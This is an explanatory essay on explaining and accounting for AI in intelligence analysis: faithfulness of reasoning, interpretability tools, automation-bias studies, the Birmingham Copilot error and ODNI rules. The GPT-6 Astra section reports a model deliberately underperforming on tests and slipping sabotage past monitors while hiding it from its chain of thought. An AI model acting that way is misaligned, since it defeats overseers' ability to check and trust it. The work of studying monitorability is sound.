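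For a few kinds of question, the written steps can be made faithful by design. The model translates the question into a short computer program, and an ordinary computer runs it. The answer to "how many of these ships called at both ports?" then comes from the program, which an analyst can read. She still has to check that the model translated the question correctly. The approach doesn't extend to open-ended questions, as Young notes, because a question such as "what does this government intend?" can't be written as a program.

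Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. If the model argues that the fire was an accident because the depot had reported a faulty valve that morning, the analyst can look for the report about the valve. She can judge the argument by that evidence, whatever happened inside the model. But she can't use the reasoning to predict how the model will assess the next fire.

### GPT-6 Astra

Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Monitorability means that someone reading the chain of thought could tell that the model was misbehaving. It is a looser requirement than faithfulness, because this may be possible even if the account is incomplete.

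According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Gizmodo quotes stronger wording from the model's safety documentation: "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability".

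These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and says it found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. So Astra may well be both better behaved and harder to check. This is awkward for a buyer, because the evidence that it behaves better comes from the company that sells it. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

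The design of future models could make this worse. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which runs the text through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation before it writes a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they mainly feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard. An agency could write a similar standard into its contracts, though it would have to be willing to turn down a more capable model that failed to meet it.

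### Looking inside the model

The remaining approach is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise one concept, such as "this text is deceptive", from those numbers. Probes take little computing power, but they can detect information that is present in the activations and that the model never uses. According to The Next Wave, the NSA's researchers and their partners are looking for signs of uncertainty in the activations, and hope eventually to tell an analyst what made the model uncertain.

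In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a more ambitious tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns the activations at any point into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, then or later, even if it never says them.

A language model processes text in layers. Let h be the list of numbers at layer ℓ. A small change in h alters the numbers at the final layer, and a table of all those effects is called a Jacobian. The researchers computed it for 1,000 prompts and averaged the results, over the current position in the text and all later ones, to get one table J for each layer. Then

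word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's table for converting final-layer numbers into a score for each word, "norm" rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging picks out words the model could produce in many situations, rather than those it is about to produce in this one. Once someone has computed J, applying it takes one multiplication per layer, so it is practical to run on a lot of text.

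Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model completing the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, 8, but it appears in the lens partway through the model's processing. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Written reasoning offers no test quite like this, in which researchers can change the supposed reason and see the answer change with it.

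They tested this more systematically by asking the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapping in a different item before it answered. When they used the lens's own patterns to make the swap, the new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88 per cent of trials. They then split the model's fuller representation of each item into the part the lens can read, typically 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the readable part worked in 59 per cent of trials, and swapping the rest worked in only 5 per cent. The lens therefore reads a small part of what goes on in the model, but that part largely determines the model's answer.

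In one case, when a model read search results that contained a hidden instruction, the words "injection" and "fake" appeared in the lens. An agency could use this method to flag documents from the open web that may contain hidden instructions. It would first need to know how many hidden instructions the method misses and how many harmless documents it flags.

For most other purposes, the lens can't yet give an analyst what she needs. It only has labels for single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It also lists words without grammar. If it displayed "arson", "port" and "doubt" during the Cartagena summary, she couldn't tell whether the model doubted the arson or the closure of the port, or which article had raised the doubt. Even Gurnee and colleagues can't interpret some of the lists.

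Much of a model's processing also bypasses the part that the lens reads. When the researchers suppressed that part, the model could still judge the tone of a text and extract facts from a passage about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning collapsed and its summaries became much worse. The lens might therefore show little about why a language model assigned an article to a particular topic. Gurnee and colleagues are not comfortable claiming that the lens is sufficient for monitoring, since a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the part it reads.

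Other tools fill some of these gaps. Attribution graphs trace which internal features led to one particular output, and some methods describe activations in full sentences. These sentences can express relations between concepts, but they take more resources to produce and may themselves be made up, which was the original problem.

The main experiments were on Anthropic's own models. The company has released the code, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. An agency that keeps such a model on its own computers could try the lens now. An agency that rents a commercial model would have to rely on the supplier, as it would with Microsoft's backdoor scanner.

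### Which method answers which question

An analyst who wants to know where a claim came from should start with the citation and the record of what the search program retrieved. If the claim is important, someone should also alter the cited passage and run the model again, which can show that the claim depends on the passage. If the test doesn't show this, the claim may have come from the model's training, and no method described here can reliably trace it to a particular web page.

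An analyst who wants to know what would change the conclusion can test it directly by changing something and seeing what happens. With a readable model, she can work out the effect by hand. With a complex classifier, she can use Shapley values to choose which features to change first, but she should also try changing them in pairs. For a written assessment, she can look in the chain of thought for assumptions to test, though the most important one may be missing. Inspecting the model's internals can sometimes confirm that a particular concept made the difference, but for now that takes a researcher with access to the model's weights.

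She can't learn from any of these explanations how often the system is right. To find out, the agency has to keep the system's past outputs and compare them with what turned out to be true. Suppose auditors have reviewed 200 queries that the classifier scored at about 0.80. If they confirmed violations in 160, she can treat the score as roughly the chance of a violation, give or take six percentage points. If they confirmed violations in only 100, a score of 0.80 means even odds, however convincing the Shapley values look. This method works for query audits and ship warnings because somebody eventually finds out whether the system was right. For a judgement about what a foreign government intends, that may take years, if it happens at all, and by then the agency will probably have replaced the model.

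## How AI advice changes analysts' judgement

An analyst can use AI advice badly even when the tool is accurate and its explanation is faithful. She may accept the advice despite other evidence in front of her that it is wrong (automation bias), or reject good advice because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion).

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that automation bias can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). An analyst who relies on a news-monitoring system makes an error of omission if she assumes that nothing has happened because nothing has appeared on her screen.

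Relying too much on automated systems and relying too little on them have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 in which the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries failed. Three people died, partly because the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

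### How much should an alert count?

To judge whether someone relies too much on an alert, we need to know how much evidence the alert provides. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the fire at the Cartagena depot was sabotage. A tool then flags the fire. The tool flags 80 per cent of sabotage cases and 20 per cent of other fires.

Out of 1,000 such fires, about 100 would be sabotage, and the tool would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 180 of the other 900. The chance that a flagged fire is sabotage is therefore 80/260, or about 31 per cent. The calculation is the same as for a classifier's precision, with the analyst's own starting estimate in place of the share of articles that matter.

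An analyst who reads "flags 80 per cent of real cases" as "80 per cent likely to be real" gives the alert far too much weight, unless she started at 50 per cent. An analyst who ignores the alert and stays at 10 per cent is also wrong, because it has more than tripled the odds. The absence of an alert is also evidence. If the tool had not flagged the fire, the chance of sabotage would have fallen to 20/740, or just under 3 per cent.

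Two analysts who start from different estimates can also disagree about an alert without either being biased. This makes automation bias hard to measure in real intelligence work, so researchers prefer tasks with a known right answer.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia and China. The participants were members of the public, not analysts. Each used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's.

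After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten timed rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice supposedly came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and the instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

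Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then settle as people learned more about it, and their results roughly matched this. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

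If the pattern holds for analysts, an hour's introduction to AI could do harm by teaching sceptics just enough to trust it. The experiment doesn't show this directly, since it compared people with different backgrounds rather than training anyone. It also included few people with the strongest backgrounds in AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 got the study's questions about AI right, although the measure of background also included people's experience of AI and how much they had heard about it.

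### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. Cadets aren't analysts either, but they are more like the people who will use such tools than the public is.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
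| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The third row is the most useful measure of automation bias, because the second includes rounds in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. On either measure, cadets were less than half as likely to be misled.

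Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they accept that they haven't proved it. Guessing could also explain it, since the public sample scored only 52 per cent in practice on a question with two possible answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The gap remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, but other differences between the groups could still account for it. They took part three years apart, one before the release of ChatGPT and one after, and all the cadets were volunteers from one institution.

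I doubt the fourth row's apparent finding that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues describe the row as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals are too high for that. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should have been about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted anyone. The paper's total is 1,592. Many of the supposed rejections were therefore probably cases in which people were right the first time, the AI agreed, and they kept their answer.

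In the last two rows, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Yet the advice was no more accurate when the adviser was "extensively tested", so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing rather than to performance, and a similar claim in a supplier's brochure could have the same effect.

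### Do explanations help?

An explanation should help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. If people accept more of both, the explanation has only made the AI more persuasive.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with AI advice. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The participants weren't doing intelligence work, but the result gives reason to doubt that adding written reasons to each alert would fix automation bias.

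Making people think before they see the answer seems to work better. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who received it straight away with an explanation. They also liked the system less, so an agency that chooses software by asking staff what they prefer may pick the version that misleads them more.

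Romeo and Conti reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite. The most effective designs prompt users to think critically about the advice and verify it independently, whereas explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Some explanations are still useful. When the software links a claim to the sentence it came from, the analyst can check that sentence and reject the claim if it isn't supported. A fluent account of why a fire was probably sabotage mainly gives her reasons to agree. Even an explanation that accurately describes how the software reached its conclusion can persuade her of something false.

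### Officials prefer a second source

Studies of people who produce or use intelligence are rarer and less exact. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) wrote *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* at the Alan Turing Institute's security centre. Two British government bodies commissioned the project, GCHQ, which intercepts communications, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments. The researchers spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials faced a threat to an election and discussed invented outputs from a classifier.

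The officials were generally more confident that AI could identify events than that it could work out causes. They were also more willing to trust its findings when non-AI sources that they could interpret supported them. These results are evidence about attitudes rather than accuracy. The study had no comparison group without AI, and Hughes and colleagues warn that people may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

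Both preferences are sensible, but a second source helps only if it is independent of the first, which is easy to misjudge.

The first alert raised the chance of sabotage from 10 to 31 per cent. A second tool, which also flags 80 per cent of sabotage cases and 20 per cent of other fires, then flags the same fire. If its errors are unrelated to the first tool's, it will flag 64 of the 80 sabotage cases that the first tool flagged, and 36 of the 180 other fires. The chance of sabotage therefore rises to 64 per cent, which changes the judgement from "probably not" to "probably".

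If both tools had read the same agency report and the second repeated the first's verdict, it would flag the same 260 fires and the answer would still be 31 per cent. An analyst who counted the second verdict as independent would more than double her estimate with no new evidence. If she also counted a third tool that had read the same report, her estimate would rise to 88 per cent.

Real tools usually fall somewhere between copying each other and judging independently. If the second repeats the first half the time and judges independently the other half, the right answer is 40 per cent. To work out such a figure, she needs to know which sources each tool used, and preferably how often they have made the same mistakes. Their separate error rates aren't enough. A planted story is particularly dangerous because whoever planted it may have made sure every tool would find it.

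She can also count the same evidence twice with only one tool. If she read the agency report before settling on 10 per cent, and the tool then flagged the fire because of that report, her estimate already reflected some of the evidence behind the alert.

### The match that never took place

The best-documented case of an AI error in an intelligence assessment comes from the police in Birmingham, England. On 6 November 2025 the football club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The city council's safety advisory group advised that no Maccabi fans should attend. The group relied heavily on West Midlands Police, whose written intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United that had never taken place.

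The invented match did not cause the original ban. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, set out the dates in a letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The group gave its advice on 16 October. The match appeared in a report that the police wrote afterwards for a meeting on 24 October, when the group intended to consider the matter afresh.

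Other AI material did reach the group before the ban. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that an AI search had supplied some of the questionable information in a letter that a police commander sent the group on 10 October. The letter was about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played in 2024. The MPs did not identify which claims came from the AI search.

An interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the reference to the West Ham match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". It was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke identified in the report of 24 October. Another was the claim that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that people who were apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group had thrown one Maccabi supporter into a canal, so the report had reversed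 the victim and the attackers. It also gave the number of Dutch officers deployed as 5,000, although Dutch commanders said it was 1,200.

Cooke attributed the assessment partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The errors about Amsterdam mostly exaggerated what Maccabi fans had done. Some of the material had also bypassed the force's intelligence staff, who might have checked it. The case therefore isn't a clear example of automation bias. Officers had official Dutch reports that contradicted several of the claims. Nobody has published which of those claims came from Copilot, so we can't tell how much the AI changed officers' view and how much it supported one they already held. It is still alarming that the false match stayed in the assessment, because anyone could have checked it against a fixture list in a minute.

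The chief constable, Craig Guildford, then gave MPs incorrect accounts of where the match had come from. On 1 December he said the source was "social media scraping", and on 6 January 2026 he said it was a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about the use of Copilot, which was apparently unauthorised. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

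On 14 January the home secretary declared that she had no confidence in Guildford (Cyprus Mail, 2026), and two days later the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, issued a statement on his retirement (IOPC, 2026). In August the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer. Its statement also says the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, which seems to conflict with Cooke's dates unless it means the decision to keep the ban in place.

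West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The ban would prevent a repeat of the Copilot error if staff followed it more closely than the earlier rules, but it would not have stopped officers from overstating what the Dutch police told them.

### When the machine helps to frame the question

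In the aircraft experiments, people answered before they saw the advice, so the researchers could see whether it changed their minds. An analyst working with a language model may have no first answer to change. She may ask it which explanations to consider, or begin from its draft of the key judgements, as the CIA's planned AI coworkers would allow.

There is a good argument for treating the model in these cases as a co-author of the reasoning, not just a faster way to find and sort material. Suppose the analyst asks it what could have caused the Cartagena fire, and it suggests arson by a criminal gang, a faulty valve, careless welding and sabotage by a foreign state. She investigates all four thoroughly but never considers that the owner might have burned the depot for the insurance, because the list looked complete. No test of whether she accepts wrong advice would catch this, since each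 suggestion was reasonable and she checked them all.

The problem grows when many analysts use the same model. If five analysts think independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of thinking of the right explanation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent. If all five start from one model's list, which has a 30 per cent chance of including it, the chance stays at 30 per cent. They will also agree with one another, which their managers may mistake for confirmation.

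Junior analysts learn partly by writing a poor draft and having a senior colleague criticise it in detail. If a model produces a competent draft, they have less to argue about and may get less practice at forming a view, a skill they will need when the model is wrong. The senior colleague's job changes too, because she has to judge reasoning that may not be the junior analyst's own.

It is uncertain how large these effects are among working analysts, and colleagues, editors and report templates also shape how people think. But analysts can take some easy precautions, such as writing down their own explanations before consulting the model, or using several models and comparing their lists. IARPA's REASON programme similarly aims to produce software that comments on a draft an analyst has already written, pointing out missing evidence and weak reasoning. The analyst then has her own first answer,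 although she may still give the comments too much weight.

In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers can't attend a foreign government's meetings or watch its missile sites, so they delegate collecting and interpreting that information to an intelligence service.

An analyst who uses AI delegates some of the work that policymakers have delegated to her. If she uses software only to gather information, such as by reading a million articles, she still decides what it means. If she also has the software interpret the information, the policymaker relies on a judgement that she did not form, even though she is the one who answers his questions. She may be able to repeat the reasons in the model's draft, but to answer a question the draft doesn't cover, she needs to have thought about the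 subject herself.

### Track record against explanation

It may seem unfair to demand explanations from a machine, because policymakers already rely on human experts whose brains nobody can inspect and who often can't say accurately what led them to a conclusion. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long accepted this kind of opacity, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades knowing from experience that it worked but not how. On this view, an agency should judge a system by how often it is right, and prefer an opaque system with a proven record to an explainable one without.

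For frequent tasks with clear outcomes, this is largely correct. If a ship-warning system has been right in 9,900 of its last 10,000 warnings, an explanation of how it works adds little to the evidence that it is reliable. Intelligence analysis also leaves more of a track record than people tend to assume. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports against what later happened. The human analysts who made them did very well and were, if anything, less confident than they should have been. An agency could score an AI system's forecasts in the same way and compare the results with its analysts' scores.

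Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still be the better choice, unless an adversary can choose which errors it makes. For example, if one tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users catch half the errors, they accept wrong answers 5 per cent of the time. If a better tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time and its users catch only a tenth of the errors, they accept wrong answers 1.8 per cent of the time.

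The reply to London's argument is strongest for rare and contested events. A system that assesses whether governments are about to invade their neighbours might have only ten past cases after several years. Getting eight of them right would be weak evidence that it is reliable, because a system that is right only 60 per cent of the time would do at least that well about one time in six. The next case may also have little in common with the previous ten.

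Sometimes people can't agree on whether an AI system's assessment was right, so its record depends partly on who judges it. If a warning leads to diplomacy and no invasion follows, the warning may have been a false alarm, or it may have helped prevent one. If a government masses troops and then withdraws them, analysts may argue for years about what it intended.

Human experts face the same shortage of cases, so this doesn't show that they are more reliable. It does change what the policymaker can reasonably ask for. He can ask an analyst which reports she relied on, what she assumed and what would change her mind, and he can have another analyst challenge her answers. None of this requires access to her brain. Similarly, a useful explanation from an AI system gives the sources behind each claim and the assumptions the conclusion depends on, in a form that somebody can check without trusting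 the system.

Such an explanation can also reveal what a track record would miss. Each of the two tools that flagged the Cartagena fire could have a long, accurate record of catching 80 per cent of sabotage and wrongly flagging 20 per cent of other fires. The analyst would still put the probability of sabotage at 64 per cent instead of 31 if she didn't know that both tools had relied on the same report.

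## Rules for labelling, sourcing and answering for AI-assisted analysis

American agencies have detailed rules on how a report must present its sources and its doubts, and ODNI wrote the main ones before analysts had language models. To see what they require of an analyst who uses one, suppose a model has read the coverage of the Cartagena fire and drafted two sentences for policymakers:

> Saboteurs set fire to a fuel depot in Cartagena on Tuesday, injuring three workers and closing the port to tankers. More attacks on the port are likely.

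Forty outlets carried the claim that the fire was deliberate, but all of them copied one reporter. After reading the coverage, the analyst put the chance of sabotage at 10 per cent. She raised her estimate to 31 per cent after the detection tool, which in this version works from satellite pictures, flagged the fire.

### Naming the sources

Directive 203, the analytic standards that ODNI issued in 2015, doesn't mention AI, but it applies to every analytic product, including those drafted by AI. Under its first tradecraft standard, a report should identify the sources and methods behind its judgements and describe how credible they are, including a source's access, motives and possible bias, and any sign of deception. Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, governs citation in reports based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public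 information.

The draft cites no sources. A model could easily add forty accurate citations, and the policymaker would think the claim of arson was well supported. The analyst should explain that all forty articles trace back to one local reporter who named no source. A model can write that too, but only if the system recorded that the articles had a common origin.

Directive 203 requires the sources on which a judgement is based, which is stricter than requiring sources that agree with it. A citation that the model added after the judgement was made therefore looks compliant but arguably breaks the standard.

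Analysts may also need to cite the AI tools they use. Federal News Network reports that on 2 December 2024 ODNI signed a standard for citing public and commercial information, including AI-powered services. According to MeriTalk, the standard, known as 206-01, covers AI-generated reports, classification models and generative AI, though ODNI acknowledged in it that new technologies may not fit its categories. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT With New Standard*, a guide from the software vendor Babel Street, gives a sample citation that names an AI platform and includes the full prompt.

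Some people want analysts to disclose their prompts routinely, and prompts are worth keeping because their wording can influence the answer. The question "Who attacked the depot?" assumes that somebody attacked it, and a reviewer who sees the question can discount the answer. But the prompt alone isn't enough to reproduce the answer. Mistral's answers about the village of Volnoye changed from one attempt to the next, and the answers of a system with retrieval also depend on what was in its document store that day. To reconstruct how an answer was produced, a reviewer would also need the model's version, the retrieved passages and the answer itself. Policymakers have no use for most of that, so the agency could store the full record with the report and give only the tool and its task in the citation. This would also avoid circulating a list of what its analysts want to know.

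The record of a chatbot's answer has to last as long as the report that uses it. MeriTalk notes that agencies often keep their own reports permanently, while outside material cited in them may have a different retention period. A chatbot's answer exists only where somebody saved it, whereas a library may still have a cited newspaper in twenty years.

### Likelihood, assumptions and alternatives

Directive 203 defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "unlikely" as 20 to 45 per cent, so the analyst must call sabotage unlikely at 31 per cent. The model's output presented sabotage as a fact. It also described further attacks as "likely" because the word is common in sentences of that kind, although nobody had estimated a probability.

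A report may also give the analyst's confidence in a judgement, which depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence and how well she understands the subject. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Software could enforce that rule almost perfectly, and could also check that every judgement has a word from the approved list, as the CIA's planned AI coworkers might. But it can't determine from the draft whether 31 per cent is the right number.

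The analyst must state any assumptions the argument depends on and explain what follows if they are wrong. The model's written reasoning may not list them all. She must also assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgement.

One of ODNI's 2015 standards requires a report to explain whether its main judgements differ from earlier ones, so a model drafting the report needs to see the agency's previous assessment. But analysts must also be alert to the influence of existing positions, and Young found that models often follow an earlier answer without acknowledging it. The agency can reduce this conflict by having the model write its first draft without the old assessment, then asking it to compare the two.

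With all this done, the paragraph might read:

> A fire at a fuel depot in Cartagena on Tuesday injured three workers and closed the port to tankers. Sabotage is unlikely. The evidence for it is an unsourced claim by one local reporter, which forty outlets copied, and an alert from a tool that also flags a fifth of ordinary fires. We assume the tool works as well on this depot as it did in tests. If it doesn't, sabotage is very unlikely. A faulty valve, careless welding or insurance fraud could also explain the fire, and the inspectors' report on the valve would help us tell which. This is our first assessment of the fire.

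The revised version is about four times as long as the draft, and it leaves out the prediction of more attacks because nothing supported that prediction. A model could have written all of it, given the right facts. But the news coverage didn't include the articles' shared origin, the tool's error rate or the analyst's starting estimate, so somebody had to have recorded them.

ODNI lets agencies apply the standards to suit a product's purpose and deadline, so a warning to ships, for example, can be much shorter.

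### Telling readers that AI took part

ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when data they receive was "produced or substantially influenced by" the intelligence community's AI. Agencies may withhold the notice to protect an operation, security, or sources and methods.

The directive contains no test for "substantially influenced". The analyst rewrote most of the paragraph, but the model chose the subject and the order, and other AI systems had translated the articles and picked them from a million others. If all of that counts, nearly every report based on foreign news will carry the notice and readers will stop noticing it. But a test that covers only finished text would allow a model to suggest the central idea of an assessment without anybody telling the reader.

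A label that named the task would be more useful than a general warning. A policymaker who reads "AI translated the sources" knows to ask whether a linguist checked the translation, and one who reads "AI drafted the judgements" knows to ask the analyst what she changed. The NGA has a label for the extreme case. In 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described products that the agency prepares and sends out from a template with "no human hands" involved. That label is clear, but it suits a count of ships at a pier much better than a judgement about why they are there.

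Labels can also mislead, since a claim that a tool had been tested was enough to sway the West Point cadets. Putting the tool's false-positive rate on the label would be more useful than calling it "validated".

The label should also stay with the text when someone copies it. If a second analyst pastes the Cartagena paragraph into her own report without the label, a model that later reads both reports may treat them as two human assessments that agree, and so count the original draft as evidence for itself.

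Directive 505 mostly exempts free public AI that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everybody else. An analyst who pasted the news coverage into a free chatbot might therefore owe her readers a citation under standard 206-01 but no notice under Directive 505. (The exemption dates from January 2025, and Congress has legislated on AI tools since, so it may be narrower now.)

### Who answers for the paragraph

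Under Directive 505, the agencies' staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. They must also be able to review and challenge the AI's findings, and to reject or replace them when appropriate.

To be able to reject a draft, an analyst needs its sources and the time to read them. If checking a paragraph properly takes 15 minutes and her manager expects 40 paragraphs a day, she needs ten hours. She will start approving drafts that merely look right, though she will still be accountable for them.

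A supervisor could test whether analysts read the drafts they approve by planting some that contain a known mistake. A low rejection rate doesn't settle the question, because it might mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is reading. If analysts approved 20 of 50 planted drafts, their approval of the other drafts would be much weaker evidence that those drafts were sound. The agency would have to keep the planted drafts out of finished reports.

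To be accountable, senior officials also need to know which tools their staff use. The chief constable in the Maccabi Tel Aviv case did not know this. Directive 505 would help by requiring agencies to audit their AI periodically, tell users how to report poor performance and track where each model came from. Agencies must also enter each model in a shared registry once the community's chief AI officer has designated one. Inputs and outputs must be traceable "to the maximum extent practicable".

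Commercial models make these duties hard to meet in full. The registry entry can give a model's name, version and uses, but the supplier may refuse to disclose the training data. ODNI wants agencies to give at least 30 days' notice of expected changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers could change it with less notice, unless the contract prevents this. For unexpected changes, agencies need only give notice as soon as practicable.

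### What survived the change of policy in June 2026

Directive 505 is based partly on National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024 and which is no longer in force. The memorandum came with a framework for managing the risks of AI in national security. ODNI told the agencies to adopt the restrictions and minimum safeguards in both documents, and to assess the impact of their AI systems accordingly.

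On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary, the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office must write new policy on governing AI in national security systems. It is unclear whether the 2024 framework that accompanied the Biden memorandum lapsed with it. That framework let agencies waive its minimum practices if they reported each waiver within three days.

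The duties that affect the Cartagena paragraph don't depend on the Biden memorandum. ODNI set out the rules on notice, accountability, rejection, audits and the registry in the directive itself, which takes its authority from statutes and an older executive order. Those rules therefore appear to still be in force, unless ODNI has amended the directive since June. Directive 203 doesn't depend on the memorandum either, and its latest amendment strengthened it slightly by requiring analysts to train in the standards every year.

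### What Congress has passed

Congress passed the fiscal 2026 intelligence act in December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* reports that when the Senate Intelligence Committee approved its version, its chairman, Tom Cotton, said the bill would create guidelines for buying and using AI tools. The act also restricts the Chinese company DeepSeek's application on intelligence agencies' systems.

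The fiscal 2027 bills would go further into how analysts work. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which Cotton reported as S. 4615 on 20 May, would turn most of Directive 203 into law for all-source products. Each product would need a separate section explaining its sources, uncertainties, assumptions, alternatives and any change from earlier judgements. Products under 300 words and those written for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt. The Cartagena paragraph would be exempt if issued alone, but not as part of a longer report. Agencies would also have to measure how well they follow the standards and use the results to evaluate individuals.

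If AI does the measuring, analysts could learn which phrases score well, as with the query classifier, and a language model could write a flawless section on tradecraft for a badly reasoned report.

The bill's AI provisions would require stronger labels only for intelligence that could help in choosing targets for lethal attack. Each label would have to identify the system, its task and someone who could answer questions, and stay visible to everyone who later handled the data. For other intelligence, the agencies' chief AI officers would only study whether to label information that AI had generated or heavily modified, and how to keep the label attached. This gap is odd, because a policymaker deciding whether to impose sanctions over a port fire also needs to know that a model drafted the assessment. Directive 505 already requires some notice.

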